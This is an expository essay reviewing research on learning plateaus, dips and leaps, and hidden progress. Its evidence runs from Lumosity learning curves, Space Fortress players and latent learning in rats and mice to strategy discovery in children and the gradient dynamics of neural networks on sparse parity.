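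The most general check is to simulate records, as Harris did with invented rats. The typist can fit a smooth curve to her record, add random scatter of the right size to the curve to generate a few hundred imaginary records, and see how often they contain a flat stretch as long as hers. If she found her stall by searching a whole year for the flattest month, she has to find the flattest month in each imaginary year too. Otherwise she would be comparing her flattest month with their typical ones.

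## Records of individual learners changing their methods

A learner who changes her method may get worse before she passes her old level, as the Space Fortress player seemed to do. Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt built a framework around this pattern, which they call plateaus, dips and leaps. Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues write in *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments* that a learner can leave a plateau by inventing a method, developing one or simply practising. They expect that inventing or developing a method will often, but not always, cause a dip. A leap may follow if the new method works.

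The framework is hard to refute as it stands, because a dip with no leap after it can be explained as a new method that failed, and a leap with no dip before it as an easy change of method. To test the framework, researchers need to know how often dips come before leaps and whether learners change their methods at those times.

### Breaks in 25,280 learning curves

Changepoint analysis is a family of statistical methods for locating where the behaviour of a series changes. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, applied it to scores from Lumosity, an online service of short mental-training games. (Hardy worked for the company that runs it.) They took the first 500 scores of everyone who had played one of four games at least 500 times, giving 25,280 curves from 22,460 people. In Speed Match, players judge whether each symbol matches the previous one,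 and in Memory Match whether it matches the symbol two back. In Lost in Migration, they indicate which way the middle bird of five is facing. In Word Bubbles, they think of words that begin with three given letters.

The model starts from a power law for scores:

f(t) = u − a(t + d)^c

Here f(t) is the score on play t, and u is the asymptote. The parameters a and c set how far below the asymptote the learner starts and how fast she approaches it (c is negative), and d shifts the curve sideways. In the piecewise version, she can switch from one such curve to another.

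Suppose a learner's score on play n is 50 − 30n^(−1/2). On her hundredth play she scores 47, and her scores are slowly approaching 50. She then changes her method, and her score on the m-th play with the new one is 60 − 30m^(−1/3). Her score drops to 30 at first and is back to 45 by the eighth play. From the thirteenth, she scores higher than she would have if she had kept the old method. On the 27th she scores 50, which she would never have reached with the old method.

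Each extra piece adds five adjustable numbers, so a model with more pieces will fit better even when the learner never changed anything. To guard against this, Donner and Hardy removed isolated low scores, which made up less than 2% of the total, and required every piece to cover at least 50 plays. They chose the number of pieces using a standard statistical penalty for complexity. They also compared each new piece with an extension of the piece before it. The new piece had to fit better all the way to the end of the record, even after they left out the five scores that the earlier piece fitted worst.

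They tried the procedure on 4,000 artificial records with one to four pieces. It wrongly found a break in 17.9% of the records that had none, compared with 48.4% without the last precaution. It found no break in 22% of the records that had at least one, and it got the number of pieces wrong in 56% of all records. The procedure is therefore unreliable for counting how many times any one person changed, but it can still describe a large group.

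In the real data, one power law fitted the average curve for each game almost perfectly. But according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth curve was the best description for only 14% to 22% of individual players, depending on the game. If all the players had followed one smooth curve, with random scatter like that in the artificial records, it should have been the best description for about 82% of them.

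The breaks improved the fit only modestly. After subtracting the estimated measurement noise, Donner and Hardy found that one power law explained 86% of the variance in scores and several explained 91%. The extra pieces accounted for about a third of the variance the single curve had left unexplained. The fit also varied by game, rising from 63% to 72% in Speed Match and from 91% to 95% in Word Bubbles.

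At a typical break, the score dipped and then leapt. It dropped immediately at 78% of the breaks, and at over 80% the new curve passed the projection of the old one within 50 plays. The search for breaks can itself produce a pattern like this, as Harris found with his artificial rats. Donner and Hardy therefore joined pieces of real curves in random order and ran the same search on them. The dip and the later rise remained after they subtracted the result.

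The drop does not seem to be necessary for improvement. Scores also rose after transitions that began without one, and deeper drops were followed by only slightly larger gains.

### What else could cause a break

Lumosity recorded scores but not methods, so Donner and Hardy inferred changes of strategy from the shape of the curves. This inference is weaker than the size of the data set suggests, because the scatter in the artificial records was independent from one play to the next, while real players have good and bad months. A player who slept badly all through March or bought a faster computer could easily produce a separate piece of the curve without changing strategy. The correction for noise has the same weakness, because Donner and Hardy estimated noise from the differences between neighbouring scores, so a slow drift in sleep or motivation would count as learning.

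They considered whether several people had shared an account, but that would not explain why later pieces are usually higher. They also considered forgetting, which could explain a drop but not a rise above the old curve. When they sorted the transitions into four groups by how much time the plays around them had taken, the dip and rise looked similar in all four, so long breaks from practice were not the main cause.

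Long breaks can nevertheless imitate the beginning of the pattern. Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, examined 39,157 Lumosity records from Lost in Migration and another game. After 100 days away, players had lost about 20% of the improvement they had made since they started, and after 400 days about half. One play was enough to recover nearly all of it. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to readiness for the task, such as remembering the keys and what to look at, and assume that the underlying skill is permanent. Their preferred model is

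y = A − U[e^(−λj) + (τ + (1 − τ)L)e^(−βk)]

The score y depends on j, the number of games played so far, and k, the number played in the current session. A is the asymptote, U is the range of possible improvement, λ is the speed of slow learning, and β is the speed of getting ready. L is the share of readiness lost since the last session, which grows with the length of the break, and τ sets how much warming up the player needs without a break. With Kumar and colleagues' illustrative values, a player scores 71 at the end of her fourth session, 43 on her first game after 300 days away, and 67 on the next.

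The model produces a sharp dip and a fast recovery without any change of strategy, but the recovery only returns the learner to about her earlier level. The model therefore cannot explain the more important part of Donner and Hardy's finding, which is that the new curve stays above the old one for 50 plays.

A harder task can produce the whole pattern, including the leap. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* defines performance as skill multiplied by the rate at which a person gets work done, which falls when the task is too far above her skill. In this model, if the task gets harder each time her skill catches up with it, her performance levels off, dips and then passes its old level. The symbols in Speed Match range from coloured circles to Japanese characters, so something similar could happen there if players moved to a harder set partway through.

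### Records in which the method is known

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by recording how people do the task. In 1998 Peter Delaney, Lynne Reder, James Staszewski and Frank Ritter reanalysed experiments in which people repeatedly saw problems such as 45 × 27. Before each answer, people had 850 milliseconds to choose whether to remember the answer or calculate it. The researchers could therefore fit separate power curves to the answers each person chose to remember and those each chose to calculate.

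They did this for everyone who had used both methods on at least 30% of trials. In all 46 comparisons, the two curves predicted a person's times better than a single curve did. The single curve added useful information in only one comparison.

The procedure helped produce this result. People who chose to remember had about a second to answer, while those who chose to calculate had 18 seconds, so their choice predicts the time fairly well whatever the shape of the curves. The experiments are better evidence about how people switch. On average, people changed method two or three times per problem, and when they went back and forth, they did so over about half of the trials, so a model with one abrupt change would misdescribe them.

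Delaney and his colleagues also examined a case where they knew when the learner changed methods. A man known as G.G. practised mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions. After the 500th, he learned a method that put less load on his memory but worked only for problems with a two-digit multiplier, such as 69 × 4,957. In the example they plotted, he was at first slower than his old curve predicted, and then his times fell more steeply than before.

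Using separate curves for the two periods improved the fit for all eight sets of problems to which G.G.'s new method applied, but also for four of the ten sets to which it did not. The largest improvement was for single-digit problems read aloud, where the method was of no use to him. Even in this carefully recorded case, then, a break in the curve was not a reliable sign of the change the experimenters had made. G.G. may have made smaller changes of his own, such as remembering some products he used to work out.

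Performance can also leap after a change of method without a visible dip. Malinovitch, Jakoby and Ahissar (2020), in *Training-induced improvement in working memory tasks results from switching to efficient strategies*, used a memory game in which a red circle appears every two seconds in one of eight places. The player presses a key if the circle is where it was n steps earlier, and n rises as she improves. With n = 3, the obvious method is to remember the last three places in order and shift them all along with each new circle. A better one is to count the circles "one, two, three, one, two, three" and replace only the place remembered under the current number.

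Fourteen people learned the better method from a short video after their first session. Their average n rose from 2.65 to 3.25 in the second session and 4.3 in the third. Another fourteen, who had trained without instructions for an earlier study, averaged 3.96 in their fortieth session. The instructed group's average did not dip, although the scores of one or two members may have.

The uninstructed group described their methods every week, and four judges who did not know their scores read the descriptions. Six people clearly described the better method, and each of them improved more than any of the other eight. This is strong evidence that the method mattered. We can learn little about plateaus from it, because four of the six had found the method within the first week, leaving only two people with a longer record from before the change. The other eight gave descriptions too vague to rule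 any method in or out.

A learner's average speed may stay the same during a change of method. In *A Shift in Task Routines During the Learning of a Motor Skill* (2008), Adi-Japha, Karni and colleagues had seventeen students type the same five-key sequence 150 times. For about eleven repetitions, fourteen of the students had more erratic times but were no faster or slower on average. Their times later steadied and were faster than projected from their early progress. The researchers suggest that the students were mixing an old movement routine with a new one during the erratic period.

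If so, the scatter showed a change that the average did not, and the typist could look for the same sign in her own scores. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers searched each record for a steady stretch followed by an erratic one, and such a search will sometimes find that pattern by chance. They report that they ruled out random noise, but the article does not include the analysis.

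### The case of player 3534

Space Fortress records nearly everything a player does, so researchers can look for a change of method without asking the player. Destefano and Gray had nine students play for 31 hours each, with eight five-minute games per hour. The group's average score rose smoothly, although individual scores did not. Their main example was player 3534, whose score dipped in hour 19 and jumped in hour 20.

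Players fly a small ship around a fortress. Ten hits, at least a quarter of a second apart, make the fortress vulnerable, and two quick shots then destroy it. Mines also chase the ship, and shots can't damage the fortress while a mine is on the screen. Each new mine appears five seconds after the player last destroyed a mine or the fortress.

A very fast player can therefore keep the mines away by destroying the fortress every few seconds. Player 3534 tried this in game 74. The player destroyed far more fortresses but lost the points for mines, and the total score fell by about 2,000, or roughly 20%. The player dropped the tactic immediately. The best tactic that Destefano and Gray found is to make the fortress vulnerable and then wait, with the ship pointing to where the next mine will probably appear. The player shoots the mine and then immediately destroys the fortress.

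Destefano and Gray located the stretch around hour 19 with a changepoint method called Symbolic Aggregate Approximation. It sorts each hour's score into one of four bands, and a move between bands marks a place to look more closely. The method is crude because even a smooth rising curve climbs through the bands in steps, as their own illustration shows, so a step does not prove that anything changed suddenly.

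They then made a component measure for the waiting tactic by counting the mines the player destroyed within one second of destroying the fortress. This count held steady during the dip in hour 19 and rose sharply in hours 20 and 21.

The rise is good evidence that the player used the waiting tactic far more from hour 20 on. It is weaker evidence about the dip, because the measure was steady in hour 19. By that measure, the player was using the tactic no more than before. Researchers could use the game's detailed logs to check directly for the new flight pattern that Destefano and Gray inferred. If they are right, the ship's paths in hour 19 should look more like those in hour 20 than those in hour 18.

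A second account of the case makes such a check more important. In their chapter, Gray and colleagues describe an unnamed player who briefly kept the mines away in about game 72 and invented something in games 137 to 160, which are exactly hours 18 to 20. This appears to be player 3534, but the chapter describes a different invention, in which the player hits the fortress only nine times and gets the tenth point of vulnerability by shooting a friendly mine. Destefano and Gray had credited that trick to player 4171, who adopted it after 25 hours. If both accounts concern the same person, one research group has attributed the same dip to two different inventions.

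### How often does a dip lead nowhere?

Destefano and Gray chose hours 15 to 20 with the whole record available, and they devised their component measure after seeing the leap. This is a sensible way to discover tactics, and it revealed some that the game's designers had not anticipated. But it cannot show how often a dip comes before a leap, because Destefano and Gray do not list the other dips in the nine records or report what followed them.

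Many of those dips would occur by chance. In a flat series of random scores, one score in three is lower than both its neighbours. Nine players with 31 hourly scores each have 261 scores with a neighbour on both sides, so about 87 small dips would appear by chance. A steady upward trend would reduce that number, as would counting only deep dips, but a researcher who looks for a dip just before a leap will often find one.

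Gray and colleagues try to filter out chance and tiredness by comparing several measures at once. If all the measures fall together, they assume the player is sleepy or distracted. They look more closely when some rise while others fall. The idea is good, but in their example an analyst marked the interesting periods by hand. A player can also produce this mixed pattern by trading one kind of point for another, without inventing a new method.

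Risky play can also make a learning curve jagged. The chapter describes a program that learned to play Tetris for the highest score, and its curve also had plateaus, dips and leaps. Tetris awards far more points for clearing four lines at once than for clearing them one at a time, but a player who waits for four has to let the pile grow dangerously high. Gray and colleagues attribute the jagged curve to that risk. A program that played only to clear lines had an almost flat curve.

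Some dips in performance lead to no improvement, as with Player 3534's experiment in game 74. Gray and colleagues also describe people who type by looking at the keys and try to learn touch typing. Many return to their old method, mainly because the new one is hard to learn and makes them slower at first.

In just under 20% of Donner and Hardy's transitions, the new curve had not passed the old one within 50 plays. This is a rough estimate of how often a change fails, and the true rate is probably higher. They required each piece to cover 50 plays, so a player who tried something for 20 plays and gave it up would probably leave no trace in the results. They also included only people who had played a game at least 500 times, which excludes anyone who got worse and quit before then.

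A learner can also adopt a new method without a visible jump in score. Player 4171's trick saves about three points for each friendly mine, and 70% of mines are friendly, so in a game with 30 mines it would save about 63 points. That would be too small to notice in a total of several thousand. Not everyone improves in jumps, either. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* sorted the learning curves of eight climbers by eye and found that four improved continuously, two or possibly three suddenly, and one not at all.

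To test the framework fairly, researchers would define a dip before anyone looks at the records, then mark every dip in every record, along with comparable stretches that have none. Judges who could not see the later scores would then examine the logs for signs of a new method. If Gray and Lindstedt are right, the judges should find new methods more often in the dips than in the comparison stretches, and dips with a new method should lead to larger gains than dips without one.

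A learner in the middle of a dip has to judge her new method with only part of her record. Some methods detect changes as the data arrive, and *A simple and flexible Bayesian method for inferring step changes in cognition* (Lee, 2019) mentions one from 2007. They could show the typist that her scores have changed, but not whether they will recover. If she has just switched to touch typing and fallen from 40 words a minute to 20, her old speed is the wrong standard for the first few weeks. She should keep a separate record for the new method and see how fast her speed is rising. If she gains two words a minute each week, she will be back at 40 in ten weeks, or somewhat later if her gains shrink.

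## Tests that reveal learning the score does not show

To find out whether someone is still learning while their score is flat, researchers can use a probe test, for example by adding or removing a reward. They can also measure something besides the score, such as response time or brain activity.

Hidden progress can take three forms, and a test that detects one may miss the others. First, a learner may have knowledge that she isn't using because she is tired or has no reason to use it. A typist in this state would type faster if offered a prize. Second, one part of the skill may be improving before the whole can benefit. A prize would then do little, but a separate test of that part would show a gain. Third, she may already be performing better in a way her score doesn't measure, such as typing the same 40 words a minute with less effort. She could check this by typing while holding a conversation.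 This third kind of gain counts as hidden progress only if it later helps her reach a better score.

### Rats that explored without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second group from the third day and a third group from the seventh. Before those days, the second and third groups ate outside the maze, some time after each run. They kept making many errors while the maze had no food, but their errors fell sharply once they had found food there.

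Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, also at Berkeley, reported a longer experiment in 1930. Rats that found food from the first day made fewer errors each day, while rats that never found any improved little. A third group first found food on day 11, and its errors dropped sharply on day 12, according to *Latent Learning*, a Macmillan textbook page. *Tell me why*, an article on memory, reports that this group even overtook the rats that had found food from the start.

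The main evidence is how quickly the third group improved. By day 12, these rats had found food at the end of only one run. If they had learned nothing in the first ten days, they should have done about as well as the first group did on its second day. They did far better, so they had probably been learning the maze without showing it. Tolman called this latent learning.

Psychologists have disagreed about what the rats' behaviour implies about the role of reward in learning. In a textbook chapter, Ormrod (2008) argues that it casts doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which makes reward central to learning. But *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists the claim that these experiments proved learning without reinforcement as a persistent error. Even without food, the rats may have had other rewards. *Tell me why* suggests that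 getting out of the maze was a small reward, which would explain why even the rats that never found food improved a little.

This dispute matters less for plateaus than for theories of reward. Whether the rats learned from small rewards or from none, their errors showed little of that learning until food appeared. A more serious objection here is that ten days in the maze may have made the rats calmer without teaching them the route, and calmer rats might learn faster once they had a reason to.

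Testing this requires rats that get used to confinement but never explore. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a study by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats. Two groups only got used to confinement, while another explored for five days, with each trial ending at the empty place where food would later be. The type of early experience significantly affected how the rats learned once food arrived. The amount of hidden learning in ten unrewarded days therefore depends on what the animal does during them.

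Tolman went further and argued that rats form a cognitive map of their surroundings. In his "sunburst" experiment of the 1940s, he trained 56 rats on a winding path to food, then blocked it to see whether they would choose a direct route. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for such shortcuts. This weakens the case for maps more than the case for latent learning, because a rat can learn which way to turn at each junction without a map.

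### Rest and second tasks

Tiredness can also keep a learner from showing what she knows, as Adams and Reynolds found with trainees tracking a revolving target. Groups of trainees practised with few breaks for different numbers of trials, rested, and then practised with more breaks. Within a few trials of the switch, they did about as well as trainees who had taken regular breaks from the start. Psychologists call improvement after a rest "reminiscence", and some of it may come from learning that continues during the rest.

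A distracting task can also hide learning. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Both Improve Dual Task Performance*, people tracked a moving target while doing something else, and one segment of the target's path kept repeating. During training they showed no benefit from the repetition. In a later test they followed the repeated segment better than a random one, which suggests that they had learned it during training but the second task had kept this from showing in their performance.

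Researchers can also use a second task to find gains that the first task's score doesn't show. In 1958 Harry Bahrick and C. H. Shelly had people respond to visual signals in sequences that varied in predictability, sometimes while also doing a listening task. With practice on a predictable sequence, people got better at doing both tasks at once, even after their scores on the visual task alone had levelled off. Bahrick and Shelly took this as a sign that the visual task was becoming automatic. Bryan and Harter had no such measure of how automatic their students' letter habits had become.

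The method has two weaknesses. Doing two things at once is itself a skill, so a typist who takes the combined test every week may get better at combining the tasks while her typing stays the same. A researcher can avoid this by testing different people at each stage of practice. A person can also protect one task by neglecting the other, so the researcher has to score both. Even a clean result would show only that attention had become available. To support Bryan and Harter, the researcher would also have to show that learners with more spare attention leave the plateau sooner.

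### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

A child can find 18 + 5 − 5 by adding and then subtracting, or just answer 18. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) studied how children come to use this shortcut by having German second graders solve such problems once a week for eight weeks. Eight of the 39 children used the shortcut in the first session, so the researchers followed the other 31.

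The researchers filmed the children, timed each answer and asked straight afterwards how they had got it. They classified the answers by rules given in Siegler (2006), *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*. An answer counted as a conscious shortcut if the child gave it within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and reported no adding or subtracting. It counted as an unconscious shortcut if she was just as fast but said she had calculated. Answers that took at least eight seconds, with visible adding and subtracting, counted as calculation.

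Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. This order was clearest among children who received only problems the shortcut could solve in some sessions. On the three trials before their first conscious shortcut, they used the unconscious version 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment. These children also discovered the shortcut earlier than those who received mixed problems, and applied it more often to new problems, including ones where it gave the wrong answer.

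Most of the children soon began to report the shortcut to the same adults, which suggests that they had been unaware of it earlier rather than hiding it out of politeness. A child who had said she added only because she thought adults wanted to hear that would have needed some reason to change her answer.

The children did not report using the shortcut, but their solution times revealed it. They averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before their first unconscious shortcut and less than three seconds on the shortcut trial itself. Whether progress is hidden depends on what the observer measures. A teacher who timed the answers would have noticed the change at once, but one who only marked them right or wrong might have missed it for weeks.

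After children first reported the shortcut, they used it consistently for the rest of that session. A week later, fewer than 35% used it on any of the first four problems, but more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session. A teacher who gave only four problems each week would have seen little sign that most of the class had discovered the shortcut.

The times alone do not show whether anything was building up before the first fast answer. Siegler and Roberto Araya wrote a computer model in which something does build up. The program starts by calculating every answer. With practice it can interrupt the calculation, at first only after adding the first two numbers and later before adding anything. It can report a method once the number of uses, multiplied by the average time per use, passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a calculation that takes 12 seconds passes it on the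 first use, while a three-second shortcut has to be used four times. The model shows that gradual changes could produce the children's sudden ones, but it is modest evidence that they did, because Siegler and Araya built it to reproduce those results.

Reaction times can also reveal knowledge in people who fail a direct test. In *Visual statistical learning in children and young adults*, 45 people who had watched a stream of images did no better than chance when they tried to complete its three-image sequences. Yet they reacted faster to an image in third place (429 milliseconds) than to one in first or second place (467 and 472). Some may have known a little and guessed badly, since chance scores on a short test do not prove ignorance. The result is still a good reason to record reaction times as well as right answers.

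### Brain activity before a change of strategy

In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts*, Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of a new strategy while people were still using the old one. They scanned the brains of 36 people who were shown patches of coloured squares inside a frame and pressed a left or right button according to which corner the patch was nearest. After 336 trials, the patch's colour also began to predict the correct button perfectly, but nobody told the participants.

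The experiment included a probe test: in 32 of every 168 trials, the patch was exactly in the middle, so its position was no help. People who consistently pressed the button that went with its colour on these trials must have learned the connection. Eleven people switched to using colour, most of them abruptly. Another 16% of the group noticed the connection but did not use it, so their button presses did not show what they had learned.

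The researchers then trained a computer program to tell from patterns of brain activity whether a person was looking at red or green. The program succeeded using activity from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline at the front of the brain, during roughly the last five minutes before people switched. They were still answering by position, so they did not need the colour. They also slowed down a little before the switch and sped up after it, a small version of the dip and leap seen in longer records.

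From this signal, Schuck and colleagues could sort people into those who would use colour and those who would not. Accuracy peaked at 73% about one block of 84 trials before the switch. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who said that nobody would switch would have been right about 25 of the 36, or 69%. The signal tells us more about how strategies change than about whether a particular person is about to change hers. Schuck and colleagues suggest that the brain area was trying out the new strategy internally, but they call this speculation. (Anika Löwe and colleagues later reported similarly abrupt switches in simple neural networks.)

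Participants said they had noticed the colour rule at about the time they began using it, several minutes after the signal first appeared. Because people can misremember such moments, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they stopped participants as soon as they switched to the rule. Three of the nine who switched said they had noticed the rule only because they had already begun to follow it without meaning to, much like the children in Siegler and Stern's study.

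Animal studies also find that brain activity sometimes changes before behavior does. Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex shifted before a rat changed its strategy. When the experimenters changed what earned a reward, the shift came after the rat had learned of the change but before it acted differently. But Le Merre, Esmaeili and colleagues (2018), in *Reward-Based Learning Drives Rapid Sensory Signals in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, trained mice to lick a spout when a whisker moved, and found that signals in the same area developed along with learning and were correlated with performance. Those signals would not necessarily have given an observer advance warning.

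In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, researchers imaged the touch area of mice's brains as the animals learned to locate an object. Parts of the skill improved before the whole. Information about the object increased from the start of training, while information about the animal's choice appeared mostly in the later stages. The mice's brains also got better at using the touch information. A reward would not have brought out the full skill early on, because part of it had not yet developed.

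### Mice that tell two tones apart but lick at both

The best evidence for unexpressed knowledge during training comes from Kishore Kuchibhotla's group, now at Johns Hopkins University. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge* (2019), Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues trained thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and not to lick after another. Each day they removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials and recorded whether the mice still licked.

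They measured how well the mice separated the tones with an index called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of trials with the water tone on which the mouse licks. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of trials with the other tone on which it licks. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so a mouse that licks equally often at both tones has a d′ of 0. These are the averages for 14 mice between trials 1,500 and 2,000:

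| | With the tube, before | Without the tube | With the tube, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 82% | 16% | 78% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 2.46 | 0.53 |

With the tube in place, the mice seemed barely able to tell the tones apart. Without it, they performed like experts, and when it returned, they again licked in response to almost every tone. Seven mice that the researchers followed throughout training reached expert level after an average of 1,765 trials by the test without the tube, but only after 4,728 by their ordinary scores. This delay is not strictly a plateau, because the mice had made little progress at separating the tones before it began.

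The mice also differed less in how quickly they learned the task than in how quickly their performance improved. The slowest mouse took four times as many trials as the fastest to reach expert level by ordinary scores, but 1.7 times as many in the tests without the tube.

To test whether the mice licked simply because they saw the tube, Kuchibhotla and colleagues trained other mice to press a lever, with the water tube normally out of reach in both kinds of trial. The false-alarm rate still fell, from 80% to about 38%, when no water was available. They found a similar pattern in six freely moving rats whose food cup was always present, and in two ferrets.

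Licking at both tones may have been sensible early in training. A mouse loses a drink if it doesn't lick at the water tone, but loses little by licking at the other one. The researchers calculated that licking at both tones earned the most water at that stage. They also suggest impulsiveness as a cause, since the animals responded faster when they could get a reward.

### Looking for the knowledge in the brain

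In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a similar task to find out where this early knowledge came from. In eight mice, they used light to shut down the auditory cortex, the brain's main area for hearing, on 90% of rewarded trials. These mice did worse than eight control mice even on unrewarded trials, when their auditory cortex was working normally. The shutdown had therefore impaired their learning, not just their hearing while the light was on.

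The researchers also imaged thousands of neurons in five other mice as they learned. Within only 40 correct licks, a group of 155 cells began to respond late in the trial, after the mouse licked correctly. The cells responded even when no water came, but not when the mouse heard the same tone and didn't lick, or when it licked spontaneously. Drieu and colleagues concluded that the cells signalled an expected reward.

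If so, the signal can separate two kinds of error. A mouse that licks at the wrong tone expecting water has not learned the rule, but one that licks without expecting water may know it. In one mouse, the signal appeared on 101 of 423 false alarms in the rewarded condition. Across the mice, errors with the signal were most common early in training and became rare later.

Announcing the study, Johns Hopkins University (2025) said more boldly that animals that seem to be making mistakes are sometimes testing the limits of their knowledge. The missing signal suggests that a mouse did not expect water, but it does not show why the mouse licked. Drieu and colleagues list exploration, impulsiveness and disengagement as possible reasons.

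The shutdown experiments support a causal role for the signal, but the evidence is incomplete. Shutting down the auditory cortex just after a false alarm lowered the mice's accuracy on unrewarded trials over the first six days. Shutting it down after a correct lick delayed learning by some measures but did not affect accuracy on unrewarded trials. The light also silenced cells in the area other than the 155, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of those 155 cells.

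The signal faded once the mice became experts, and shutting down the auditory cortex in four expert mice did not detectably impair their performance. A researcher who measured knowledge by the strength of this signal would conclude that the experts were forgetting the task. An internal measure that tracks learning well at one stage can therefore be misleading at another.

### Better scores without more knowledge

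Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, tried the approach on 60 people, who had to learn by trial and error which of twelve invented figures to respond to. Pressing a button won money for the right figures and lost money for the others. In five blocks of 36 trials, the researchers withheld the feedback and the money and told people to carry on as before.

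As in the mice, d′ rose when the feedback stopped, by 0.47 on average. But people pressed less often for both kinds of figure. Their hit rate fell by 8 percentage points and their false-alarm rate by 15. Kurtenbach and colleagues compared several models of these choices. In the best one, people used what they had learned in the same way throughout but were less inclined to press the button when there was no feedback.

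Such a change can improve the score because a given difference in inclination to press produces a smaller difference in response rates when both rates are near 100%. Suppose the chance of pressing is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the person's inclination to press for a given figure. If x is 3 for a right figure and 1 for a wrong one, she presses 95% and 73% of the time. If she becomes more cautious and x falls by 1 for both, she presses 88% and 50% of the time. The gap between the two rates grows from 22 points to 38, and d′ rises too, although the difference in x is still 2 and she has learned nothing new.

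Despite this challenge, the evidence that the mice knew the tones still holds. A mouse that couldn't tell them apart would lick equally often at both, however cautious it became, but these mice averaged 89% for one and 16% for the other. General caution also fits the mice less well because their hit rate hardly changed. In Kuchibhotla and colleagues' modelling, a simple change in the threshold for licking fitted worse than a change in how strongly the mice held back. But with hit rates around 90%, a change would be hard to see, so caution may explain part of the effect. For the people in Kurtenbach's study, the higher d′ is not evidence of extra knowledge.

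Withholding a reward can also change how hard an animal tries. *Slow or sudden*, a review of the mouse work and related research, describes how rats trained to run for water ran faster when an expected reward did not come. The results of a test without rewards can therefore reflect effort as well as knowledge, so researchers should check whether such a test makes the animal respond more or less overall.

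Giving everyone the same final test is one safeguard against misleading practice scores. In *Speed and accuracy instructions affect two aspects of skill learning differently*, some people practiced a sequence task for speed and others for accuracy. The speed group did better on one of the task's two patterns during practice, but when both groups later took a test that stressed speed and accuracy equally, the results showed that they had learned the same amount.

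The typist should take similar care if she uses a prize to find out whether she can type faster than 40 words a minute. Suppose she reaches 48 but makes three times as many mistakes. She may only have become less careful, in which case she could have scored 48 a month ago. She should set a limit on mistakes and repeat the test with the same prize a few weeks later. A higher speed within that limit would be good evidence that she had improved, even if she still typed 40 words a minute on ordinary evenings.

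## Neural networks whose insides can be measured during a plateau

A neural network computes its answers from numbers called weights, which training adjusts. For each batch of examples, a program calculates the loss, works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change, one for each weight, make up the gradient. A flat loss means the steps are barely improving the answers. The weights may have almost stopped moving, or they may be changing a great deal with little effect yet on the loss.

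Researchers can save a copy of the network at any step, examine it without disturbing the training, and restart training from the same weights with one thing changed. They still need to check whether a score is flat only because it depends on a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question while a wrong answer stays slightly ahead. Its accuracy remains zero, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 4.6 to 0.8. Plateaus are harder to explain when the loss is flat too.

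### A puzzle with no partial credit

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a task called sparse parity. For example, each input might be a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer the product of three of them, say the 4th, 17th and 31st. If those are −1, +1 and −1, the answer is +1. A learner who has found two of the three positions still scores 50%, because the third number is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The score therefore doesn't show whether the learner is getting closer to the right set of three among the 19,600 possible sets.

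Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved rapidly. (This is a slow start, not a plateau, as with Swift's jugglers.) Two results suggest that the networks were not blindly trying combinations until they hit the right one. Blind search sometimes succeeds immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, it took about as long as before, which blind search would not explain either.

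Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. Their point can be seen in a small case with five signs, two of which matter, and a single unit that adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive. When all the unit's weights are 1, the average gradient has magnitude 0.19 for each relevant weight and 0.06 for each irrelevant one. The unit can't solve the puzzle, but training already pushes the relevant weights three times as hard as the irrelevant ones. With more signs, this difference gets smaller, and training needs many more examples to separate it from the noise.

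Barak and colleagues also proved that an idealised network must spend nearly all its training time close to chance. In the version with three relevant signs, the inputs come in three groups, each containing one of them. The network adds up each group and multiplies the three sums. Each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so if all three start at 1,

w = 1/(1 − t)

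where t is the share of the training time that has passed. Suppose each group has 10,000 inputs. Halfway through training, w has doubled to 2 and the error rate is 49.9998%. The error rate falls to 49% only when w reaches about 35, after 97% of the time.

This is hidden progress in the strict sense. It also shows that measuring progress is not enough to predict when the change will come. Extending the curve of w in a straight line would give a date that is much too late. Someone who knew the formula could find the right date by plotting 1/w, which falls in a straight line, and finding where it reaches zero.

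In their ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since training began. This measure grew gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it looked different in a network trained on noise. They chose it on theoretical grounds, because early weight changes approximate the initial gradient. They plotted the measure but did not use it to predict when particular networks would succeed.

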